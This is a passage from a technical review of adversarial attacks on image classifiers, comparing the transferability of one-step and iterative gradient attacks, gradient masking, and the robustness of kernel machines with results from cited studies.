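where g is the input gradient at the original image and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. FGSM uses only g, while an iterative attack also responds to H.

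*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares one-step and iterative attacks that use plain gradient steps. Suppose the gradient has a component γ in a direction where the curvature is λ. A single step of size β moves the image by βγ in that direction. If the attacker divides the same total step into infinitely many smaller ones, the image moves by γ(exp(βλ) − 1)/λ. The iterative attack therefore moves the image further in directions where the loss curves upwards.

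For example, the surrogate's loss might have a gradient of 1 in each of two directions, with no curvature in the first and a curvature of 2 in the second. With β = 1, the single step is (1, 1) and the iterative attack reaches (1, 3.19). Shortened to the same Euclidean length as the single step, the iterative change is (0.42, 1.35). It raises the surrogate's loss by 3.6, compared with 3.0 for the single step. On a target with the same gradient but no curvature, it raises the loss by 1.8, compared with 2.0 for the single step. If the target's loss curved in the same way as the surrogate's, the iterative attack would do better on both models.

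Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe this using interactions between pixels. Two pixels interact if changing both raises the loss by more or less than the sum of the increases from changing each alone. When the quadratic formula holds, the interactions add up to δᵀHδ, which in the example is 3.6 for the iterative attack and 2.0 for the single step. They proved that the total interaction is at least as large for an iterative attack as for a single step, even when the two changes have the same length. The proof leaves out the sign function and the projection, so it does not strictly cover FGSM and I-FGSM.

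The theorem covers only the surrogate, and the claim that large interactions reduce transfer is a separate hypothesis. To test it, Zhang, Wang and colleagues attacked 50 ImageNet photographs using four networks and perturbations of equal length. Perturbations with larger interactions transferred much less well. However, they produced these perturbations by varying the settings of one optimisation attack, not the number of steps. They had also based the hypothesis partly on earlier reports that iterative attacks transfer worse, so the hypothesis isn't independent evidence for those reports.

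One suggested explanation for poor transfer is that networks disagree about the runner-up class. If the surrogate's second choice for a picture of a cat is "dog", the attack will make the picture more dog-like. A target whose second choice is "horse" may be less affected.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information*, found that gradients from close to the original image were especially useful for transfer. They ran extra steps near the image before an ordinary iterative attack on Inception v3, then carried the accumulated gradients into the attack. One extra step improved transfer significantly, and the benefit levelled off after about five. They infer that gradients computed further from the image are more specific to the surrogate. But the benefit might also level off because averaging more gradients brings diminishing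 returns, wherever the attacker computes them.

If curvature is the problem, the number of steps shouldn't matter when the surrogate has none. On a two-class linear classifier, I-FGSM produces exactly the same example as FGSM once it has used its full perturbation budget. A Gaussian-kernel machine with a very wide kernel is close to this case. With a narrow kernel, the gradient can change direction within the budget, so the two attacks can produce quite different examples.

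### Momentum and linear backpropagation

Some methods improve the transfer of iterative attacks by making them less sensitive to the surrogate's changing gradient. The momentum iterative method (MI-FGSM) keeps a running total of the gradients,

mₜ₊₁ = μmₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ)‖₁,

and moves each pixel according to the sign of its entry in the total. The factor μ is usually 1, so the gradient at the original image still counts fully at the last step.

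Suppose a pixel's scaled gradient is 3 at the original image and −1 at each of the next two steps. I-FGSM moves the pixel up once and down twice. With momentum, the running totals are 3, 2 and 1, so the pixel moves up three times.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of momentum in ten-step attacks made on ResNet-50. Momentum raised the success rate from 36.5% to 57.9% against VGG16 and from 17.7% to 37.4% against Inception v3. Zhang, Wang and colleagues proved, under the same simplifications as before, that momentum reduces interactions. But momentum also makes a pixel's steps cancel less often, as in the example, so the whole change is larger, and the improvement might come from its size as well as its direction.

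Linear backpropagation gives a cleaner test. The usual calculation passes no gradient back through a ReLU whose input is negative. In *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Guo, Li and Chen (2020) ran the network normally but calculated the gradient as if the ReLUs in its later layers were not there. Their surrogate was VGG-19, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. They used a perturbation budget of 0.03, or about 8/255, and 5,000 test images that all the targets had classified correctly. I-FGSM took 100 steps of 1/255, enough for its success rate to level off.

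| Attack | VGG-19 (surrogate) | Wide ResNet | ResNeXt | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66.7% | 39.5% | 42.4% | 39.9% |
| FGSM, linear backpropagation | 92.5% | 55.6% | 59.7% | 55.8% |
| I-FGSM | 100.0% | 64.3% | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| I-FGSM, linear backpropagation | 100.0% | 91.6% | 92.1% | 89.9% |

Both versions of FGSM move nearly every pixel by the full budget, so perturbation size can't explain the difference between them. The altered gradient must have given a better direction.

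The improvement on VGG-19 itself more likely arises because the exact gradient is a poor guide over a step this long, as neurons switch on and off along the way. Reduced overfitting explains it less easily, since ignoring details of the surrogate should, if anything, weaken an attack on the surrogate.

Guo, Li and Chen also removed the later ReLUs altogether. Without retraining, this made the network less accurate, and FGSM's success rate against the wide ResNet fell to 28.7%, though I-FGSM's still rose to 76.7%. The right amount of retraining brought both attacks close to their success rates with linear backpropagation, but further training made transfer worse again. Making a surrogate more linear therefore helps transfer only if it stays reasonably accurate.

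The table also contradicts the 2016 result. Ordinary I-FGSM transferred much better than ordinary FGSM to all three targets.

### The size of the change

When no values are clipped and no gradients are zero, FGSM changes an image by a Euclidean length of ε√d, where d is the number of input values. This is the largest change the budget allows. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels and a budget of 16/255, the length is about 24.

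A short iterative attack rarely changes the image as much as FGSM does. In Kurakin and colleagues' version of I-FGSM, a pixel had to move the same way on at least 18 of its 20 steps to end at the full budget. If a typical pixel moved in its preferred direction three times out of four, the total change would be about two-thirds as long as FGSM's. By the first-order rule, the iterative attack would then need to be one and a half times as well aligned with the target's gradient to have the same effect.

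Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, tested whether iterative attacks transferred badly because they took too many steps or too few. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255. Researchers usually set the number of steps to the budget divided by the step size, which is just enough for a pixel's change to reach the budget. Zhang, Benz and colleagues varied the number of steps and the step size separately.

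I-FGSM transferred better with more steps of the same size or with the same number of larger steps. Both adjustments also increased the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and I-FGSM's success rate had a strong positive correlation with that length. With enough steps, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM.

The size of the change can explain why a short I-FGSM attack does worse than FGSM, but not why a long one does better, because I-FGSM has the same pixel limit and its change can never be longer than ε√d. The later steps must have moved the change in a direction that also works better against the targets. This is strong evidence that those steps don't merely fit the surrogate. At least some of the curvature that affects them must exist in other networks too.

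Zhang, Benz and colleagues also measured how far an attack pushed the correct class down the target's ranking of all 1,000 classes. The correct class ranked about 15th on average after 20 steps of 1/255, and about 40th with larger steps. Attacks that pushed the class further down on the surrogate also did so on the target, which challenges the belief that attacks stronger on the surrogate transfer less well.

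But a larger change doesn't always help. When Guo, Wang and colleagues doubled the step size of an iterative attack, success rose slightly against ordinary networks but fell by 5.2% to 9.3% against adversarially trained ones. They suggest that very large steps may cause overfitting, which doesn't fit well with the claim that one-step attacks transfer well because they avoid it.

### Could size explain the HOG results?

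The size of the change explains FGSM's lead over PGD less convincingly in Hsain and colleagues' experiment with edge features. Their PGD attack started from a random point and took ten steps of 2/255. Together, the steps added up to five times the smaller budget and two and a half times the larger one, so most pixels could have reached the limit.

PGD's changes could still have been smaller than FGSM's if many of its steps cancelled. Steps with completely random signs would have produced a change about two-thirds as long as FGSM's. But PGD at 8/255 did only about as much damage to the four classical models as FGSM would be expected to do at 4/255 to 5/255, judging from FGSM's results at both budgets. For size to explain the whole gap, PGD's steps would have had to cancel at least as much as random ones. They probably cancelled less than that, since PGD cut VGG16's accuracy to about 1%.

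Hsain and colleagues do not report the Euclidean lengths of the changes. Their cosine similarities were almost identical for the two attacks, which would imply changes of nearly equal size, but the values are too low for the stated budget, so this evidence is inconclusive.

Hsain and colleagues propose that PGD exploits complex features of the surrogate that HOG discards, while FGSM disturbs edges directly. But FGSM also did more damage than PGD to AlexNet, which doesn't use HOG. FGSM's advantage may therefore come more from the use of VGG16 as the surrogate than from edge features or kernel machines.

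### Networks that resist only their own attack

A network can learn to resist one-step attacks computed from its own gradients and still be more vulnerable to those computed from other networks. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues showed this in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), using an Inception v3 model that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step adversarial examples.

The training examples did not come from standard FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues had found that a network trained on FGSM examples could learn to read the correct answer from the perturbation, because FGSM uses the correct label. One such network classified 87.0% of FGSM examples correctly but only 76.6% of unaltered photographs. They avoided this by taking one step towards the least likely class, which doesn't require the correct label. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues used the same kind of step in their main tests,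 with a budget of 16/256. These are the error rates:

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, made on the network itself | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, made on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two steps, made on the network itself | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| One step after a random start, made on the network itself | 80.0% | 64.8% |

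The trained network was almost as accurate against its own one-step attack as on unaltered photographs. The attack from Inception v4 caused about three times as many additional errors, even though it did not use the trained network's parameters.

The cause is gradient masking. Training on one-step examples rewards a network for low loss at the point the step reaches. The network can achieve this by becoming robust, or by bending its loss near each training image so that the gradient points in a harmless direction. The one-step attack reached on average 19% of the iterative attack's loss on the ordinary Inception v3, and 7% on the network trained on one-step examples. The average cosine between the two attacks' perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

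The trained network's gradient was longer on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 compared with 0.10), so the loss around the images was not flat, but the gradient pointed in a direction unhelpful to an attacker. Masked gradients also make a network a poor surrogate. Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of the one-step examples made on the trained Inception v3, compared with 39.2% of those made on the ordinary version.

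To get around the masking, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues moved the image a short random distance before computing the gradient. In the FGSM version of this attack, the attacker first computes

x′ = x + α · sign(z),

where z is Gaussian noise, and then

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓL(f(x′), y)).

This attack still requires only one gradient. With α = ε/2, it raised the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%, a larger increase than two gradient steps without randomness produced. A random direction therefore worked better for the first step than the network's gradient at the original image.

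The random start made the attack transfer less well. One-step examples from Inception v4 gave the trained Inception v3 an error rate of 36.3% without a random start and 31.4% with one. Some loss is expected when α is half the budget. The random move and the gradient step then cancel in about half of the pixels, so the change is only about 71% as long as FGSM's. Only half of the budget follows the gradient, so to first order the expected effect on the target is also halved. The ordinary Inception v3's error rate fell much less than this estimate might suggest, from 43.8% to 42.6%.

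Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found the same kind of masking on MNIST, using standard FGSM with a budget of 0.3. One adversarially trained network misclassified 3.7% of the FGSM examples made on itself and 29.3% of those made on a different network. A network trained with some input pixels randomly hidden did not show the effect, perhaps because hiding them made the training attacks more varied.

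Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, adds examples made on other networks whose weights are fixed, so the network in training can't weaken those attacks by distorting its own gradient. They tested it on 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training. Under the most effective attack, the ordinary Inception v3 had an error rate of 51.2% and the adversarially trained one had 40.8%. Ensemble training with three other networks lowered the rate to 33.4%, although errors on unaltered photographs rose slightly, to 24.2%. The networks remained vulnerable to white-box attacks with several steps or a random start.

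FGSM examples transferred better in these tests than examples from iterative or random-start attacks. A single step also did better in the least-likely-class results. One-step examples made on Inception v4 gave the ordinary Inception v3 an error rate of 43.8%, while Kurakin and colleagues' examples, made with 20 small steps towards the least likely class, gave similar networks error rates of 30% to 31%. But those 20 steps may have changed the images less than the single step did.

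### FGSM in the 2026 benchmark

Wang, Ge and colleagues compared 27 gradient-based attacks under the same conditions in February 2026. They made the examples on ResNet-50 from 1,000 photographs with a budget of 16/255, then tested them on ResNet-50, seven other ordinary networks and five defences. FGSM came 26th, with an average success rate of 30.3%, and only I-FGSM did worse, at 27.7%. MI-FGSM averaged 38.3%, and the best attack, Maximin Expected Flatness (MEF), averaged 77.5%. MEF searches for examples whose loss on the surrogate stays high under further small changes.

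These averages understate how well FGSM transfers because they include the surrogate, ResNet-50, which FGSM fooled only 49.2% of the time and I-FGSM 99.6%. Without ResNet-50, FGSM averages 28.7% and I-FGSM 21.7%, and FGSM rises to 24th. FGSM beat I-FGSM on all 12 other models. The margin was 54.6% to 36.5% on VGG16 but only 11.9% to 7.5% on a vision transformer, which has a quite different design.

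In the benchmark, I-FGSM took only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. A pixel changed by the full budget only if its gradient kept the same sign at every step, so I-FGSM's changes were almost certainly smaller than FGSM's. MI-FGSM used the same number and size of steps and transferred better than FGSM to 11 of the 12 models. The exception was a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. FGSM transferred better there, by 15.8% to 13.3%.

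## Are kernel machines harder to fool?

On small, simple images, many kernel machines withstand direct attacks better than networks with ordinary training, especially when the attacks are allowed large perturbations. The advantage depends on the kernel, its bandwidth and the training loss, and it shrinks on harder images. Gradient masking also makes some kernel machines look more robust than they are. Adversarial examples made on a neural network would provide an independent check, but the largest comparison so far did not include any.

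### The 2026 comparison

In November 2026, Yadav and colleagues compared kernel machines and networks on five image datasets. FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits) contain small greyscale images. SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 contain colour images. The kernel machines were ridge regressions, logistic regressions and SVMs, each with a Gaussian or Laplacian kernel. The networks were fully connected networks, LeNet (a small convolutional network) and a much larger WideResNet. For each type of model, the researchers kept the version with the highest accuracy on unaltered images, without selecting for robustness.

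They attacked each model with 100 steps of PGD and with AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size, and reported whichever accuracy was lower. The table gives accuracies under PGD alone, for models without adversarial training:

| Model | Clothing, unaltered | Clothing, 8/255 | KMNIST, unaltered | KMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, 20/255 | KMNIST, 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3% | 66.3% | 92.6% | 86.7% | 69.5% | 13.5% |
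| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2% | 73.0% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 62.6% | 12.5% |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.0% | 69.1% | 90.5% | 82.9% | 60.4% | 11.4% |
| Gaussian SVM | 89.6% | 50.7% | 93.1% | 83.0% | 49.5% | 3.9% |
| LeNet | 90.5% | 26.9% | 95.5% | 87.3% | 57.6% | 4.1% |
| WideResNet | 93.6% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 30.7% | 0.1% |

On clothing images, every kernel machine in the table was far more robust than either network at a budget of 8/255. On KMNIST, the networks were still ahead at that budget, and the Laplacian machines overtook them only at larger ones.

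Gaussian kernel logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST at 40/255, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained LeNet, 20.1% for an adversarially trained fully connected network and 12.5% for Gaussian ridge regression. This attack was two and a half times as large as the 16/255 changes used to train the networks, but the kernel machine had not been trained against any attack. Yadav and colleagues also searched for the smallest change that would fool each model on each of 423 KMNIST images. The median change was nearly twice as large for kernel logistic regression as for the adversarially trained networks.

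The 73.4% is an outlier even among kernel machines. No other kernel machine in the table kept more than 14% at the same budget. The paper is also inconsistent about one of the comparisons, giving the Gaussian SVM 16.2% in the text and 3.89% in the appendix.

Gaussian logistic regression was more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. It classified 87.0% of clothing images correctly, compared with 90.5% for LeNet and 93.6% for the WideResNet. On QMNIST the figures were 97.5%, 98.9% and 99.5%. Both the robustness and the lower accuracy may arise because the model hadn't fully fitted its training images. Tsilivis and Kempe found that a kernel machine trained by gradient descent learns its most robust features first, so one that hasn't fully fitted its training images may rely less on fragile features. Yadav and colleagues did not test this explanation.

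### Harder images and tabular data

On CIFAR-10, Yadav and colleagues tested only five two-class tasks, such as telling aeroplanes from frogs. Kernel machines beat the fully connected network on four of the five, by at most 4 percentage points. LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines under the ℓ2 norm and more robust under the ℓ∞ norm. On SVHN, with all ten classes, Laplacian ridge regression was about as robust as the fully connected network.

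They also used three tables of data, on phishing websites, bank marketing and personal income, with an attack called CaFA that keeps each altered record plausible by respecting rules found in the data. At the smallest attack budget, the network was more accurate than ridge regression on the income data (64.2% to 51.2%) and the phishing data (42.0% to 31.1%). On the bank data, ridge regression was slightly ahead at the smallest budget and well ahead at the largest (85.9% to 64.6%).

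The evidence for a general advantage therefore comes mainly from greyscale images, on which kernel machines are already fairly accurate.

### Bandwidth and smoothness

In a kernel machine with a Gaussian kernel, a training point's effect on the gradient is greatest at a distance of σ. With a Laplacian kernel, the effect at distance r is proportional to (1/σ) exp(−r/σ), so it is strongest right next to the point and fades more slowly.

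The earlier example with training points at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, labelled +1, −1 and +1, shows what this does to robustness. Suppose each machine matches the labels exactly. The table gives the slope of its score just inside the outer points, and how far those points are from the decision boundary:

| Kernel | Slope | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, very wide | 4.00 | 0.29 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 2.48 | 0.37 |
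| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |
| Laplacian, very wide | 2.00 | 0.50 |

With a very wide Gaussian kernel, the machine fits a parabola, which is steep at the outer points, so a small move is enough to change the class. With a Laplacian kernel, the machine fits straight lines between the points, and its boundary is exactly halfway between points with opposite labels. In this example, this boundary stays there at any bandwidth.

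Narrowing the Gaussian kernel also moves the boundary towards the halfway point, but it flattens the slope much more than it improves the robustness. A narrower kernel can therefore make a machine slightly harder to fool while making it look far more robust than it is. Judging by the slope at σ = 0.5, an attacker would have to move an outer point by 1.4 to bring its score from 1 to zero, but 0.48 is enough. At σ = 0.2, the slope is almost zero, but the boundary is barely further away.

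Yadav and colleagues found similar patterns in real data when they varied the kernel bandwidth in ridge regression. Narrower Laplacian kernels generally kept more accuracy under strong attacks, but were sometimes less accurate on unaltered images. The pattern was less consistent with Gaussian kernels and depended more on the dataset.

One set of experiments varied smoothness using the Matérn family of kernels, which runs from the Laplacian kernel to the infinitely smooth Gaussian. Smoother kernels were less robust on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST, but clothing images showed no clear pattern. All these attacks used PGD, so the results may reflect misleading gradients as well as true robustness.

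A theoretical bound seems at first to favour wide kernels instead. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the attacker change the kernel's features φ(x) directly, by up to a distance δ. The worst squared error is then

(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)²,

where ‖f‖ is the function's complexity as measured by the kernel. This is at least as large as the worst error from any change to the input that moves the features by no more than δ. For a Gaussian kernel, doubling σ doubles the size of the input changes that a given δ covers.

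However, a wide kernel may need a much more complex function to fit the same labels. In the three-point example, ‖f‖ grows like 2.8σ² as the kernel widens. For an input change of fixed size, δ shrinks like 1/σ, so δ‖f‖ grows like σ and the guarantee gets worse. When a nearly linear score fits the labels, ‖f‖ grows only like σ, so δ‖f‖ stays roughly constant and widening the kernel doesn't weaken the guarantee. The best bandwidth therefore depends on how much the score has to curve to fit the data.

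### Less favourable findings

Han and Rubinstein also found that attack success dropped sharply for narrow Gaussian kernels with other pairs of digits. Their gradient attack made two-class SVMs classify 3s as 4s 100% of the time when σ was 7.1, 53% when it was 3.2 and 15% when it was 2. Accuracy on unaltered digits was 99.5% in all three cases.

The gap between the classes helps explain the drop. Han and Rubinstein measured what share of the training 3s that the SVM relied on had a 4 within about 2.8σ. Beyond that distance, a training point's pull is less than a tenth of its maximum. The share fell from 100% to 62% and then to 0.3% as the kernel narrowed. With the narrowest kernel, the 4s would exert hardly any pull on an attack that starts from a 3.

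In ten-class models this resistance was mostly masking, since an attack that followed the ratio of the top two scores fooled the narrow SVMs every time. The ratio attack also succeeded every time at all the other bandwidths Han and Rubinstein tried, from σ = 7.1 down to about 0.2. The total change to the pixels averaged about 18 for Gaussian SVMs with σ = 1 and about 20 for linear SVMs, so by this measure the nonlinear machines were no harder to fool. The ratio attack was less effective on USPS, another set of handwritten digits, where it raised the success rate from 38.2% to 71.2%. It works badly when the runner-up's score is negative, so the SVMs may not be truly robust on the remaining 29% of images either.

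The ratio attack also worked through a surrogate. Examples made on one narrow Gaussian SVM fooled other such SVMs trained on different images 65% to 72% of the time. They fooled an RBF network with 600 units 61% to 69% of the time, compared with 80% for the best direct attack on that network. The generous scoring inflates the transferred rates, and an RBF network resembles a Gaussian-kernel machine much more than an ordinary network does. Still, a narrow kernel machine can be a useful surrogate if the attacker follows the right quantity, in this case the ratio.

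In the MIT master's thesis *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, Wang (2021) concluded that kernel classifiers and neural networks are "non-robust in similar ways". According to Yadav and colleagues, the experiments covered SVMs with linear and Gaussian kernels. Wang's theory suggested that accuracy on unaltered data and accuracy under attack are more likely than not to be misaligned. Someone who wants a robust classifier should therefore choose a suitable type of model or train directly for robustness.

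Much of the disagreement disappears when we compare models of the same type. Yadav and colleagues' Gaussian SVM was not very robust either. On KMNIST at 40/255 it was no better than LeNet, and on clothing at 8/255 it was 18 points less accurate than the Laplacian SVM. Their best results came from Laplacian kernels and Gaussian logistic regression, neither of which appears in the earlier experiments. They attribute the difference to the choice of kernel and better tuning.

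The studies also measured different things. Yadav and colleagues compared kernel machines with networks at a fixed perturbation budget. In most of their tests, Han and Rubinstein fixed the number of steps and checked whether the attack eventually succeeded. A kernel machine can be fooled by every attack that runs for enough steps and still require a larger change to the input than a network does.

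### Robustness that disappeared without gradients

The clearest case of masking in a kernel model comes from random-feature classifiers. These approximate a kernel machine by replacing the sum over training points with a weighted sum of many random waves, such as cos(⟨w, x⟩). The kernel determines the distribution from which the frequencies w are drawn. For a Laplacian kernel, this distribution is heavy-tailed, so a few frequencies are extremely high.

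Yadav and colleagues attacked these classifiers with PGD and with SPSA, a method that doesn't use the model's gradient. SPSA adds a tiny amount to some pixels and subtracts it from others at random, then makes the opposite change and compares the two losses. Averaging several such comparisons gives an estimate of the gradient. These are the accuracies of a Laplacian classifier with 50,000 random features on KMNIST:

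| Budget | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| 1/255 | 87.2% | 77.1% |
| 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| 20/255 | 81.1% | 8.6% |
| 40/255 | 71.2% | 8.1% |

Under PGD alone, this classifier looks nearly as robust as the Gaussian logistic regression that kept 73.4%. SPSA shows that it is almost defenceless.

High-frequency waves can flip the sign of a score's gradient while barely changing the score. For example, the score x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its slope, 1 + 10 cos(10,000x), is negative at about 47% of points, so a gradient attack often moves the wrong way. Comparing the scores at two points 0.001 on either side of x gives a slope between 0.46 and 1.54, which always has the right sign. Gaussian random features rarely have such high frequencies, and PGD did more damage than SPSA to the classifiers that used these features.

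### What SPSA can miss

SPSA also did less damage than PGD to the ordinary kernel machines, which Yadav and colleagues took as confirmation that the machines' gradients were not masked. This is weak evidence, because SPSA would usually do less damage than PGD even if PGD were finding poor adversarial examples. Yadav and colleagues estimated each SPSA gradient from 16 random comparisons, or 32 for logistic regression. With 784 pixels, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is typically only about 0.14 for 16 comparisons and 0.20 for 32, although the errors partly cancel over many steps. On KMNIST at 40/255, for instance, Laplacian ridge regression kept 61.4% accuracy under SPSA and 13.5% under PGD.

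SPSA is also unlikely to expose the kind of masking Han and Rubinstein found. In a Gaussian machine without a constant term, any change to the input shrinks every class's score by a common factor, among other effects. This shrinking reduces the differences between the scores without changing their order, so an attack that tries to reduce those differences can appear to progress by moving the input away from all the training data. The common factor cancels in the ratio of two scores, which is one reason the ratio attack works better. Han and Rubinstein warned that reducing the difference between the top two scores has the same flaw as lowering the top score.

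The cross-entropy loss that Yadav and colleagues used depends only on differences between scores. With ten classes, if all the scores are close to zero, the probabilities are nearly equal and the loss is about 2.30, even if the correct class still has a slightly higher score than the others. If the model instead gives a wrong class a probability of 45% and the correct class 40%, the image is misclassified, but the loss is only 0.92. Maximising the loss could therefore lead an attack to a correctly classified image instead of a misclassified one. This also applies to SPSA, which maximises the same loss.

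It is unknown whether this affected the 73.4% result. The appendix compares SPSA with PGD for Gaussian logistic regression on clothing and QMNIST, but on KMNIST it includes only the adversarially trained version, which lost less accuracy under SPSA than under PGD at every budget listed. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks developed for networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines. They consider this unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth losses, on which gradient attacks work well. But a smooth loss can still be flat, or have gradients that lead away from the decision boundary.

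An example made on a neural network would avoid both problems, because the attacker uses neither the kernel machine's gradient nor its loss. Transferred examples have exposed gradient masking in networks trained on one-step attacks. If transferred examples lowered the accuracy of Gaussian logistic regression below the published 73.4% at the same budget, they would prove that figure too high. If they did not, the machine might still be vulnerable to a different attack.

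Yadav and colleagues did not run this test, since they computed every attack on the model they were trying to fool.

### Kernel machines that learn features

A recursive feature machine adjusts its kernel to the task. It starts as an ordinary kernel machine and repeats these steps:

1. Train the machine with the current kernel.
2. Compute the input gradient ∇f(xᵢ) at each training point.
3. Average the matrices ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ to get a matrix M.
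4. Replace the kernel K(x, z) with K(√M x, √M z).

Each diagonal entry of M is the average squared gradient for one input feature. If these are 4 and 0.04 for two features and the other entries are zero, a difference of 1 in the first feature now counts as 2, while the same difference in the second counts as 0.2. The new kernel is more sensitive to the features that had more effect on the previous machine's score.

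Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues introduced the method in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), after finding that networks appear to do something similar. If W is the weight matrix of a network's first layer, WᵀW shows which combinations of inputs the layer amplifies. They proposed that training makes WᵀW proportional to the network's own average gradient outer product, which is the same kind of matrix as M, and that the equivalent holds in later layers. They proved this only for special training procedures. In networks trained to recognise features of faces, such as smiling or wearing a necktie, the correlation between the two first-layer matrices was at least 0.97 on all four tasks. Across 121 tabular datasets, the median correlation was above 0.85.

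A network can amplify features that seem unrelated to its task. One network detected lipstick in photographs with 90.8% accuracy. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced everyone's lips with those of one person, its accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points. Replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2 points, to just above chance. A standard Gaussian kernel gives every pixel the same weight, but a recursive feature machine, like the network, can learn to give the eyes more weight.

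Learning features can make a kernel machine more accurate but less robust. Yadav and colleagues let their recursive feature machines update the kernel up to five times. Ridge regression with the original kernel was more robust than the recursive machines on KMNIST and QMNIST, and about as robust on clothing images. With Laplacian kernels, robustness fell as the number of updates increased. But the recursive machines were almost always more robust than fully connected networks in two-class tests on the three greyscale datasets.

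SVHN shows the trade-off most clearly. These are the accuracies of a Gaussian kernel with σ = 0.05, before and after feature learning:

| Budget | Fixed kernel | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.6% | 82.5% |
| 1/255 | 58.2% | 71.1% |
| 2/255 | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| 4/255 | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| 8/255 | 34.4% | 21.3% |
| 20/255 | 21.3% | 9.8% |

Feature learning helped at small budgets because it made the machine much more accurate to begin with. At 4/255 and above, the fixed kernel kept more accuracy. The kernel is very narrow, so some of that lead could come from gradient masking, which Yadav and colleagues did not check for by running SPSA on SVHN.

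The new kernel reinforces the previous machine's sensitivities. For a Gaussian kernel, its gradient is

∇f(x) = (1/σ²) M Σᵢ αᵢ K_M(x, xᵢ)(xᵢ − x),

where K_M is the kernel after the update. The matrix M amplifies the directions to which the earlier machine was most sensitive and suppresses the others. If a network trained on the same data learns a similar matrix, its gradient will tend to lie in the same directions. Attacks made on networks should therefore transfer better to recursive feature machines than to machines with fixed kernels.

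Nobody appears to have tested this prediction, and similar matrices wouldn't guarantee similar attacks. The gradients (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same outer product, but FGSM would move the input in opposite directions. M is also an average over the training set, so two models can share it while their gradients differ on individual images. Even if more examples did fool the recursive machines, those machines might just be easier to fool in general, so a test would have to compare the transferred attacks with direct attacks on the same machines.
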